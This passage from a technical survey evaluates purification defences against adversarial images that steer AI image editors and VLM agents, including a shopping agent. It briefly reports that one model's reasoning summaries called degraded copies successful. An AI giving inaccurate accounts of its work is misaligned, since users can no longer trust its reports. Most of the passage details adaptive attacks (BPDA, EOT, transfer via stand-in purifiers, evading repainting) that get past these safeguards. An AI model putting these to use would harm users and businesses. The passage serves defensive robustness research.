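$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID can show that a defence makes edits look unnatural as a group, but it doesn't measure whether each user received their own edit. If a service shuffled the clean edits so that every user received someone else's, FID would still be 0, the best possible score.

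Faces need a separate measure. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to compare the person in the output with reference pictures of that person. It reports the average similarity and the share of outputs above a threshold. The share is useful because a good average can hide a minority of users whose faces changed completely.

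### Why the prompt score ignores a new background

When Sun and colleagues repainted their backgrounds, the CLIP similarity to the original prompt barely changed. A simplified example shows why. Suppose CLIP represented each prompt or picture as a list of four numbers, for a person, flowers, a grey wall and a green wall. The prompt "a person holding flowers" might get (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). A picture with a grey wall might get (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0), and the same picture with the wall repainted green might get (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.2). Both pictures are equally similar to the prompt because its entries for the two walls are zero.

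Multiplying each picture's list by the prompt's gives 0.78 both times, because the prompt has zeros where the pictures differ. The two pictures' similarity to each other is 0.94 once their lists are scaled to the same length. Real CLIP lists have hundreds of entries without such neat meanings, but the same principle applies.

The CLIP score can rise even when an edit is spoiled. Zhao and colleagues measured an average score of 20.35 for Step1X-Edit's edits of clean pictures. Its edits of PhotoGuard-protected pictures scored 21.28 without a purifier, although they differed visibly from the edits of clean pictures. The editor may have kept less of the source picture and followed the prompt more literally.

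ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences between pictures, has the same weakness. On the older Stable Diffusion editor, clean edits scored 0.107, while edits of AdvDM-protected pictures purified with EditorClean scored 0.129. The purified edits were apparently a little more pleasing, but their similarity to the clean edits was only 18.53 dB. Zhao and colleagues note that ImageReward doesn't measure whether the person or object is still the same.

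### Comparing the defended edit with the clean edit

The clean-edit reference avoids much of this because it compares the pictures that users would receive. It still needs a correction for the editor's randomness, which would otherwise be counted against the defence.

Let $E_i(x,p)$ be the editor's $i$-th run on the clean image $x$ with instruction $p$, and let $d$ be a distance such as LPIPS. The excess damage of a defence $T$ is

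$$\Delta = \operatorname{avg}\, d\big(E_i(T(x),p),\,E_j(x,p)\big)\;-\;\operatorname{avg}_{i\ne j}\, d\big(E_i(x,p),\,E_j(x,p)\big).$$

The first average covers pairs of one defended and one undefended edit. The second covers pairs of undefended edits. Replacing $T(x)$ with $T(x+h)$ gives the excess for an attacked image. The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

| Edits compared with undefended edits of the clean image | Average distance | Excess |
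|---|---|---|
| Clean image, no defence (other runs) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Clean image, defence | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Attacked image, no defence | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Attacked image, defence | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Without the correction, the defence seems to do nearly as much harm (0.37) as the attack (0.45). With the correction, the attack adds 0.13 and the defence only 0.05. When both are present, the excess is 0.06. Nearly all the remaining damage therefore comes from the defence, and a stronger purifier would probably increase it.

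The second average has to come from the same image and instruction, because the natural variation differs greatly between tasks. For example, "make it festive" leaves an editor far more freedom than "add a black handbag".

Subtracting only the undefended variation can still mislead. If $d$ is the squared error, the average distance between defended and undefended edits splits into three parts:

$$\operatorname{avg}\, d = \|m_T-m_0\|^2 + v_T + v_0$$

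Here $m_T$ and $m_0$ are the average defended and undefended edits, and $v_T$ and $v_0$ are the variances around them. The mean squared distance between two undefended edits is $2v_0$, so the excess is $\|m_T-m_0\|^2+v_T-v_0$. A defence that blurs the input might make every edit bland and alike. This makes $v_T$ small, so the excess can be zero or negative even though the edits are worse. Repeating the defended edits as well, and subtracting $v_T+v_0$ instead of $2v_0$, corrects this.

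Zhao and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes the undefended edit repeatable but doesn't measure how much two ordinary edits with different seeds would differ. EditorClean's 19.58 dB on clean pictures might be far below the agreement between two such edits, or not below it at all. Fixing the seed is less reliable on closed editors. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) could set a seed for Google's Nano Banana Pro, but some artefacts they had seen with a fixed seed did not reliably recur.

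The clean-edit reference isn't enough on its own either, because it contains the editor's mistakes. If the editor changes the user's face with or without a defence, a defended edit can closely match the reference and still show the wrong face. For the parts the user wanted left alone, the original photograph is the right comparison. A separate success rate, measured with and without the defence, is the best check of whether the handbag appears at all.

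### Natural-looking restorations and faithful ones

A purifier that destroys detail has to put something in its place, and the most natural-looking replacement is generally not the one closest to the original. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved this for image restoration in general. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored and original pictures. Perceptual quality, in their sense, has nothing to do with the original. It is the difference between the distribution of restored pictures, $p_{\hat X}$, and the distribution of natural ones, $p_X$. The best perceptual quality at a permitted distortion $D$ is

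$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Y}}\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D,$$

where $Y$ is the damaged picture, $\hat X$ the restoration, $\Delta$ a measure of distortion and $d$ a distance between distributions. A lower $P$ means more natural pictures. Blau and Michaeli show that $P(D)$ can only fall or stay level as $D$ rises, and that it is steepest where distortion is lowest. An algorithm far from this limit can improve in both respects. One that has reached it can look more natural only by straying further from the original. The result holds for any measure of distortion, so no cleverer replacement for PSNR will remove the conflict.

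Noise might make one digit on a price tag ambiguous, with a 60% chance that it was an 8 and a 40% chance that it was a 3. The restoration with the lowest average squared error is a blend of both digits, which looks like a smudge. Its average error is 0.6 × 0.4 × $k$ = 0.24$k$, where $k$ is the squared difference between the two shapes. A generator that draws an 8 in 60% of cases and a 3 in 40% produces crisp, natural digits, but it draws the wrong one 48% of the time, so its average error is 0.48$k$.

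The second error is exactly twice the first, which illustrates another of Blau and Michaeli's results. Perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible MSE, a PSNR loss of 3 dB. The loss is small in decibels, but a buyer who would notice that a smudged price is illegible has no warning when a crisp 3 replaces an 8.

Always choosing the more likely digit is wrong 40% of the time and turns every ambiguous 3 into an 8. When Blau and Michaeli restored noisy handwritten digits by picking the most likely image, more of the digits became blank squares as the noise increased, because blank images were common in the data.

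A regenerated face can also have sharp lashes, even skin and convincing eyes but no longer look like the person, and it will still score highly on measures of naturalness. In a product photograph, a generator may invent stitching, move a port or redraw a clasp in a more common shape, so a shop could end up advertising something it doesn't sell. Small text is the hardest case because changing a few pixels can change the meaning. Diffusion purification and text replacement both lowered VLMs' scores on reading tasks in the earlier tests, and if the defence changes a letter, the editor can redraw the wrong letter cleanly.

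The trade-off between looking natural and being accurate applies only to information that the damage has made unrecoverable. Where the original pixels survive, a defence can keep them and achieve both. This favours repainting a blank wall, where a wrong guess does little harm, over regenerating a face to remove a signal that may not be there. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) makes the same point about codecs, where the trade-off disappears only if the compressed version allows perfect reconstruction. Later work, described in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), adds the data rate as a third quantity. This three-way trade-off fits re-rendering well, because an autoencoder's code or a caption limits how much of the photograph gets through.

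Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging pictures and found none that combined the lowest distortion with the best perceptual quality. They recommend reporting one measure of distortion and one of perceptual quality. The advice is sound, but the tests on repeated editing show that a suitable measure of perceptual quality is hard to find for pictures from current image editors.

### What editors change without any defence

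Current editors alter areas they should leave alone even without a defence. *PICABench* (2025) calculates PSNR only over pixels outside the edit. Nano Banana, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.1 Kontext scored between about 22.5 and 23.4 dB, and Qwen-Image-Edit scored about 20.1 dB. These scores correspond to errors of roughly 17 to 25 levels per colour value, around ten times the hidden logo's offset. Some of the measured error is probably due to slight movement, and some comes from correct changes if the mask leaves out a new object's shadow.

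A mild purifier may add little to the error the editor already introduces. If the editor's error is 20 levels and the purifier adds an independent error of 5, the combined error is $\sqrt{20^2+5^2}\approx 20.6$ levels. The user would hardly notice the difference, provided that the editor doesn't amplify the purifier's changes. The user would notice a repainted background, however, because the editor would otherwise have kept the old one in some recognisable form.

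Averages also hide the worst pictures here. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies edits to several objects at once, reports an average background PSNR of 25.3 dB and an average MSE of 0.012 for FLUX.2 [Dev]. If its colour values run from 0 to 1, that MSE corresponds to only 19.2 dB. The two averages can differ this much only if a minority of pictures changed far more than the rest. *Edit-GRPO* reports the share of pixels outside the edit that stay nearly unchanged, which distinguishes heavy changes to a small area from slight changes everywhere.

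Editing itself changes faces a great deal. In *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), the similarity between face embeddings before and after a GPT edit averaged only 0.39, where 1 is identical. The paper attributes this to the editor adjusting the face to suit the request, for instance by making it more symmetrical when the user wants to look professional. Its own method, which masks the face, reached 0.77. A defence that slightly lowers face similarity may therefore cause only a small part of the total loss, though a user who no longer recognises the face is unlikely to care how much of the change came from the defence.

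How much editors differ also depends on the task. On aerial photographs, *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Wan2.7 preserved roads and surrounding buildings fairly well, while Grok often rebuilt the entire picture. Comparable figures for small text outside the edited area are hard to find, even though slight changes do the most harm to text. A tester could measure this damage by running text recognition on the same label before and after an edit and counting the wrong characters.

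Many benchmarks now leave such judgements to a VLM. *GEditBench v2* (2026) has the judge identify the area the instruction targets, then check the rest of the image for colour shifts or altered objects. Such a judge can ignore harmless shifts that lower PSNR, but it may also miss real losses. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) tested several ways of weakening an editor's link to the source image during denoising. All of them significantly lowered SSIM outside the edit, but GPT-4.1's ratings showed a significant loss in only one comparison. Either the judge missed real damage or SSIM counted differences that no one would see, and looking at the images would show which.

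### Drift over several rounds

Users often edit a picture more than once, and each round starts from the previous output. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors on 100 sequences of eight instructions. After every round, an open VLM compared the result with the first picture and rated how well the editor had preserved the content that should not have changed. Two further models rated visual quality on a scale up to 5, without reference to the first picture.

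| Editor | Content, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Quality, round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.53 | 9.06 | 7.51 | 4.17 | 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.58 | 9.21 | 8.53 | 6.80 | 4.19 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 8.62 | 7.82 | 5.81 | 4.22 | 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.60 | 9.08 | 7.69 | 4.52 | 4.27 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.43 | 8.87 | 7.51 | 5.56 | 4.12 | 4.05 |

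The content scores, out of 10, exaggerate gradual drift because the researchers gave a sequence 0 in all later rounds once it scored below 6 for content or for following the instruction. If GPT Image 2's surviving sequences had kept their first-round average of 8.72, the table's 5.81 would mean that a third of the sequences had failed. The table therefore reflects how often long sessions fail at least as much as how far the picture drifts.

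Most editors' quality scores hardly changed, so their later pictures still looked good even though they contained less of what the user started with. Blau and Michaeli described this separation between naturalness and faithfulness. Weaker models can lose both. *MT Forcing* (2026) reports that the quality score of SenseNova-U1.5, measured the same way, fell from 4.09 to 3.03 over eight rounds. Matching points in its pictures also moved by an average of 6.34, apparently in pixels, which would be enough to sharply lower a PSNR score even if the content were intact.

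A person's identity can change in the same gradual way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows a chef whose appearance changed slightly in each round of editing and had changed substantially by the tenth. The editor was trained without the component meant to preserve identity, so the example shows how such changes can accumulate but doesn't indicate a typical rate.

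Comparing each round of editing only with the one before can miss gradual drift from the original image. In *Agent Banana* (2026), several editors' PSNR between consecutive rounds rose in regions that were supposed to stay untouched, even as those regions moved away from the original photograph. The paper suggests that repeated regeneration pulls a picture towards textures the generator tends to produce, so later rounds change less.

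Tang and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro to copy a picture exactly, then to copy the copy, and so on for 100 steps, with five runs per setting. Noise and colour casts became visible after about 5 to 10 steps. In a grid of portraits of a cartoon character whose eyes blended four colours, some eyes had lost two of the colours by the second step, and all the blends had vanished within five. The model's reasoning summaries usually described the copy as successful.

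Of 23 quality measures that need no reference picture, 21 gave better scores to noisy copies than to clean originals. On BRISQUE, one of these measures, a picture's score improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies (lower is better). Chen, Wang and colleagues chose their two quality models because these were the ones that had detected the damage. The test used AI-generated pictures and deliberately excluded photorealistic faces, so the damage might appear after fewer or more copies on a user's own photographs.

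When Tang and colleagues asked the model for a new object in each round instead of a copy, the newest object sometimes looked cleaner than the background around it. The parts the user wanted left unchanged had been through the model more times.

A re-rendering defence uses an editor to make an exact copy of the image, which adds one regeneration before the user has made any edit. If the defence runs before every round, four edits involve eight regenerations, which is within the range where the damage became visible. Alternating between two models might slow the drift or speed it up. A service can avoid most of the extra regenerations by cleaning an upload once and not cleaning its own edits between rounds, as long as the picture hasn't left the service in between.

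## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the success rates so far come from tests on hidden content made for an undefended model and then passed through a defence. These tests only show whether the defence disturbs content that wasn't designed to get past it. An attacker who knows the defence can do better, sometimes with very little work. For example, JPEG compression at quality 20 erases the faint logo on a background of grey level 203 but strengthens it at level 200, so the attacker can use level 200.

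A service can't count on keeping its defence secret either. Most purifiers are public, and Trail of Bits worked out which scaling method a product used by sending it test images.

Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression on photographs containing text, first against an attacker who had prepared only for qualities from 60 to 95. The VLM's accuracy was 47.9% at quality 50, 60.1% at 30 and 76.7% at 10, so stronger compression seemed to protect it better. Adding the perturbation trained on qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy by 8.2 points at quality 30 but by only 0.8 at quality 50, which was close to the range the first attacker had prepared for. Some of the apparent benefit of strong compression therefore came from the attacker not having prepared for it.

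### Computing an attack through a defence

Attackers usually optimise a perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD). They choose a loss $L$ that is low when the downstream model $f$ does what they want, calculate how each pixel affects it, and move every pixel a small step in the helpful direction:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the permitted limit. If a defence $T$ processes the image first, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole chain, which is

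$$\nabla_x L(f(T(x))) = J_T(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u))\big|_{u=T(x)}.$$

The matrix $J_T$ contains the derivatives of the defence, which measure how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes.

Rounding makes this matrix useless. With a step of 40, JPEG turns every coefficient between 580 and 620 into 600. A change within that range has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But the attack is still possible, because raising the block's brightness by slightly more than 2.5 levels takes the coefficient past 620, and it then decodes to 640.

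Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this problem. The attacker runs the real defence to see what the model receives, but calculates the gradient with a smooth function in the defence's place. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and replaces $J_T$ with the identity matrix. The gradient then shows that a higher coefficient would help, and PGD keeps raising it until it crosses the boundary. The substitute only needs to roughly match the real defence. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that using BPDA against purifiers assumes that they bring attacked images close to clean ones.

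A random defence presents a different difficulty, because the gradient changes with every draw of the noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it over $K$ draws:

$$g = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x;\omega_k))\big),$$

where $\omega_k$ is the randomness in draw $k$. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 but the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10. One draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An average of 20 draws gives it about 67% of the time, and 100 draws about 84%. Even a slight advantage can be enough for an attacker who repeats the step hundreds of times over thousands of pixels.

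When a defence only makes gradients useless, a gradient-based attack can fail even though a successful perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. A tester who tries only that attack records high robust accuracy, but the defence fails against a better search method. One warning sign is that accuracy doesn't fall as the permitted change grows, since a larger limit can only help a competent attacker. Another is that an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does.

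*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which introduced BPDA in 2018, examined nine newly accepted defences and found obfuscated gradients in seven. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, although their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the attack was a good one.

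### Diffusion purifiers, measured again

Diffusion purifiers are unusually hard to attack well, so for a few years they seemed more robust than they were. A purifier calls its network dozens or hundreds of times, and ordinary gradient calculation has to keep the intermediate results of every call in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing these results by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Other researchers used BPDA, which skips the purifier's gradient.

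Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted both shortcuts. The adjoint method is exact in theory but relies on a numerical solver that can be inaccurate. Where memory allowed, they calculated gradients through the full defence. Where it didn't, they calculated them through a "surrogate process", which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and used those gradients to attack the full purifier.

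They attacked classifiers on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 levels per colour value. The table shows robust accuracy under the older style of attack and under the best of theirs:

| Defence | Older attack | Robust accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP (similar to diffusion) | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
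| DISCO (not diffusion) | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |
| SODEF (not diffusion) | adjoint method | 57.8% | 49.3% |

SODEF is the most awkward case, because the classifier it protects had a robust accuracy of 53.7% without it. SODEF seemed to raise that accuracy by four points when attacked using the adjoint method, but the direct gradient showed that it lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

The choice of attack also affected the results. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is the standard test for ordinary classifiers, left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy. PGD with EOT, a simpler method that averages over the noise, left it with 46.8%. When the limit was on the total size of the perturbation instead, the two results were only about two points apart, so a weak attack doesn't always produce a large gap.

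Later work lowered DiffPure's figure only slightly. *ADBM* (2024) compares DiffPure's originally reported 71.29% with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's recommended method and 45.83% under its own attack. Since 46.8% and 45.8% are so close, there is some reassurance that they are near the true value for this kind of attack. They also show that purification still gave some protection, because a classifier with no defence usually gets almost nothing right under such attacks.

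*DiffAttack* (2023) calculates the gradient through the denoising process one segment at a time to save memory. It also adds a loss that pushes the half-denoised pictures off course, so the attacker gets a useful signal before the process ends.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attack through the whole purification chain effectively targets the diffusion model itself, so that its output follows the attacker's distribution. This challenges the usual explanation of why purification works, which is that the diffusion model pulls an attacked picture back towards natural ones. For an image editor, the purifier is therefore one more network an attacker can steer, and its output is the editor's input. *PureProof* (2026), which Lin and colleagues cite, extends such attacks to VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, that are protected by DiffPure and GDMP.

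### Repeated attempts at a random defence

Averaging over all draws, as EOT does, isn't always the best attack. Suppose half of a purifier's draws let an attack through if a patch is slightly lighter, and the other half if it is slightly darker. The two gradients cancel, leaving EOT with no direction in which to change the patch. An attacker who ignores half of the draws can still succeed on the rest. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this weakness and concentrates the attack on the vulnerable purifications.

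Succeeding on some of the draws may be enough, because people often submit the same image more than once. If each purification lets the attack through with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If an attack has a probability $q$ of 20% of surviving each purification, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A test that purifies each image only once would measure a robust accuracy of 80%. *DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* both criticise single-purification tests for this reason, and *DiffBreak* reports that diffusion purification collapses once a test accounts for randomness and resubmission.

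How much this matters depends on the product. In an image editor, the hidden logo gets another chance to appear each time the user presses "try again", though the user may reject the picture if it does. A web page can show the same image to thousands of agents, each purifying it with different noise, and the attacker needs only a few of them to act. When a VLM answers questions about an image, the defender can use repeated draws to take a majority vote. If each purified copy independently had the same 20% chance of producing a wrong answer, a vote over nine copies would be wrong about 2% of the time.

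### Adaptive attacks on an agent's purifiers

Lin and colleagues also used full knowledge of each defence to attack the purifiers protecting their shopping agent. They started from the best grey-box perturbation for each page and optimised it for 60 more steps through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients through the denoiser for diffusion. Each step averaged over two noise draws. The attack produced one perturbation that could vary freely from pixel to pixel and one restricted to coarse patterns. They scored each defence by its worst result against these two perturbations and the original.

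As before, the attacker could make visible changes to one product photo. DC-4+ is DC-4 with the noise level outside its mask raised from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Pages | Grey-box | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
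| Uniform diffusion, level 0.2 | 4.0 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The figures for JPEG and noise show little benefit from either defence against an attacker who knows about it. Without any defence, the grey-box perturbations made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so it was right on at most 28% of them. With JPEG compression on, an adaptive attacker reduced the agent's accuracy well below 28%. The comparison is a little unfair to JPEG because the adaptive attack had extra steps, but it gives no sign that compression at this quality helps against an attacker who expects it.

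According to Lin and colleagues, JPEG did better in PRAC, an earlier study of attacks on shopping agents. Compression at quality 75 cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimising through the compression raised it to 53.3%, recovering less than half of the loss. Lin and colleagues also ran PRAC's attack on their own pages, with a limit of 8 levels. PRAC's JPEG and blur defences kept accuracy at 95% or more against that attack, but only about 30% against the perturbations hardened for web processing. Some of that gap comes from the hardened perturbations' higher limit of 64 levels rather than from the attacker's preparation. Still, a tester who had used only PRAC's attack would have reported that compression nearly solves the problem.

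The adaptive figures for the diffusion purifiers are upper bounds on their true robust accuracy, because every attack misses some perturbations that work and a better search could find them. DC-4's 57.5% has much more room to fall than JPEG's 8.3%, and the search that produced it was short. Lin and colleagues used 60 steps with two draws each, or 120 gradient calculations per perturbation. Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 calculations per picture, on CIFAR-10 pictures much smaller than Lin and colleagues' page.

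Lin and colleagues tested whether their attack had finished by continuing it to 180 steps on 20 pages and adding a restart with another method. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC-4 and by 15 for uniform diffusion, so the attack on uniform diffusion had not finished. Using eight draws per step instead of two made almost no difference, which suggests that the attack was limited by the number of steps rather than by noise.

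The check is less reassuring for DC-4 than it looks. At 60 steps, accuracy was 97.5% for DC-4 and 95.0% for uniform diffusion, far above the 57.5% and 50.8% in the main test. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Perhaps the researchers continued only the free-form perturbation, while the coarse one or the original caused most of the drop in accuracy in the main test. If so, nobody has yet run the more successful attack for longer.

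A test for gradient masking on ten pages gave mixed results. DC-4's accuracy was 70% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 or 16 brightness levels, 75% at 24 levels and 30% at 128. The small rise at 24 means nothing with so few pages, and the fall at 128 shows that the gradients were of some use to the attack. But 128 levels is half the full brightness range, enough to alter much of a photo, and the agent still chose correctly on 30% of pages, so the attack's search may have been weak.

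DC-4+ has the best adaptive result, 80.8%, which is high enough to matter in practice. It loses about two points more than DC-4 does on clean pages. But the researchers ran neither check on DC-4+, and the extra noise that may protect the agent also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable. A longer attack is needed to tell how much of its 23-point lead over DC-4 is real.

### Shaping a faint signal to survive purification

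An attacker can prepare for purifiers in general without computing gradients through any of them. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) does this for protective perturbations. It builds on the idea that a purifier replaces a picture with a similar but more natural one. A perturbation that makes the picture statistically unnatural gives the purifier something to correct, even if people can't see it, so a perturbation that leaves the picture as natural as before should be harder to remove.

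Natural images have far more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones, while existing protections add mostly fine noise. Kim and colleagues divide the spectrum into bands from coarse to fine and penalise the largest relative change in any band:

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \max_b\left|\log\frac{P_b(\hat x)}{P_b(x)}\right|$$

Here $P_b$ is the average power in band $b$, $x$ is the original and $\hat x$ is the protected picture. Suppose a coarse band has a power of 10,000 and a fine band has 10. Adding 10 units to each doubles the fine band's power but raises the coarse band's by only 0.1%, so the penalty moves the perturbation towards coarse patterns.

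The method divides the picture into regions with a segmentation model and learns how strongly to blur the perturbation in each. A textured region can keep finer noise than a smooth one. The method then holds the blur settings constant and optimises the perturbation to distort the editor's internal encoding of the picture, as PhotoGuard does. The process takes about 31 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

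Kim and colleagues tested the result against seven purifiers. Three were JPEG compression, JPEG followed by upscaling, and added noise followed by upscaling. The others were DiffPure, GridPure, Impress and PDM-Pure. For each picture they counted only the purifier that weakened the protection most. The table gives the FID between edits of protected and original pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a higher value means that the perturbation disrupted the edits more:

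| Protection | Before purification | After the most effective purifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| MIST | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |

The 92.9% makes this result look stronger than it is, because BlurGuard had the weakest effect before purification. After purification it was about 10% ahead of AdvDM. The lead was larger for inpainting, at 162.9 against 133.8 for the next best method. BlurGuard was also less visible on most measures in the test shown here. A perturbation can therefore resist purification without being conspicuous.

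FID is unreliable on only 80 pictures. Purification alone also changes an edit, so some of the 107.9 could be damage from purification. A variant in the same study suggests that this damage is small. Without the spectrum penalty, perturbations of up to 16 levels scored 114.0 after purification, and those of up to 4 levels scored 28.6. The damage from purification alone can hardly exceed the lower score. The two scores also show that the effect fades quickly as the perturbation gets fainter, which is good for defenders.

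Hiding a logo is harder than what BlurGuard does, because the attacker needs one particular object to appear, while BlurGuard only has to spoil an edit. However, Kim and colleagues did not optimise through any of the seven purifiers, so an attacker could do better than their result. A dishonest generation service also has an advantage over an artist, who publishes a protected picture once and has to hope that it withstands future purifiers. The service makes new pictures every day and can adjust them whenever the defence changes.

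### Transfer between purifiers

A defender might keep the purifier secret or pick one at random for each image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that neither measure gives image classifiers much protection. They optimised perturbations of at most 4 levels through a single diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then sent the same images through eight other purifiers without using any feedback from those eight. The attack used 40 steps with five draws each and took 2.3 minutes per image.

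| Purifier in front of the classifier | Ordinary attack | Attack through the stand-in purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DC | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's abstract gives an average of 80.4% across purifiers, but that figure includes the classifier without a purifier. The average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%, against 16.5% for the ordinary attack. About 7 points of each average are mistakes the classifier also made on purified clean images. A grey-box test would still have made most of these defences look safe.

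The stand-in has to be a strong purifier. When the researchers optimised the attack through a mean filter instead, it succeeded every time against blur and filtering but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure. A perturbation that survives a diffusion purifier has to use the few features that such a purifier preserves, and weaker purifiers preserve them too. To support this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped where each purifier's output still responds to small random changes in its input, and the maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers.

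The same experiments help explain why BPDA gave earlier testers misleading results. A blurred or compressed copy looks much like its input, so it is reasonable to approximate those defences with the identity function. A diffusion purifier noticeably changes even a clean picture, so the approximation is worse. With the identity function as the stand-in, BPDA with EOT succeeded in 77.6% of cases against the mean filter but only 15.8% against DiffPure. An attack using proper gradients succeeded against DiffPure in 63.6% of cases.

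These results may overstate the danger to image editors, because any wrong label counted as a success and the classifier behind the purifiers was always the one the attacker had used. In a separate test, the researchers varied the classifier and used no purifiers. The best attack then caused an error in 71.9% of cases but produced a chosen label in only 11.7%. An attacker who wants a particular brand on a handbag needs a specific result, and has to get it from an unknown editor. Still, a service that switches at random between JPEG, SSNI and DiffPure shouldn't count them as three separate obstacles.

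### What an attacker could change against region repainting

The repainting defence by Sun and colleagues removed most hidden logos, but the attack that produced them had not been tuned to evade it. Both of the defence's models, SAM2 and FLUX.1 Fill, are openly available, so an attacker could run a copy and tune an attack against it. The following are hypotheses about how well that would work.

Gradients help an attacker less against inpainting than against diffusion purification. The inpainting model never receives the masked pixels, so for a fixed mask their gradient is truly zero, and no approximation will improve on it. The attacker can only alter the mask or the parts of the picture outside it.

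A tester could vary placement by putting the same logo, at the same size and offset, on a wall, a plain coat and a car door, and across the boundary between two surfaces. For each position, they would record how much of the logo the mask covers and how often the logo appears in the edit. The pooled signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a half-uncovered logo keeps about 71% of its full ratio. If editors behave at all like the ideal detector, partial coverage would be much less effective than it sounds. But half a star may no longer look like a star, in which case the editor would ignore it.

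Added texture might cause the segmentation step to leave out a surface, for instance if a pattern makes a wall look like a hanging or a piece of furniture. But the texture would have to be strong enough to change the mask and weak enough to leave the logo readable. A tester can look for such a texture by increasing its strength in small steps and measuring both effects. If the mask fails only after the editor stops responding to the logo, the defence is safe from this texture. A defence that selects smooth areas by a fixed threshold is probably more vulnerable than one that outlines the entire wall.

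Attacks that use meaning are harder to defend against, because they may not need a hidden shape in the background. Gemini drew the hidden Mercedes-Benz star far more often when the user asked for a car, so an editor evidently combines faint hints with the request. Ordinary visible details could give similar hints. A portrait might show a driver in the silver and turquoise of a particular racing team, with no logo, and repainting the background would not change the driver's clothes. A test could compare how often the brand appears with those colours and with neutral ones, for the same instruction. Such details could also influence the inpainting model, which takes everything outside the mask as input and might paint a logo into the new background.

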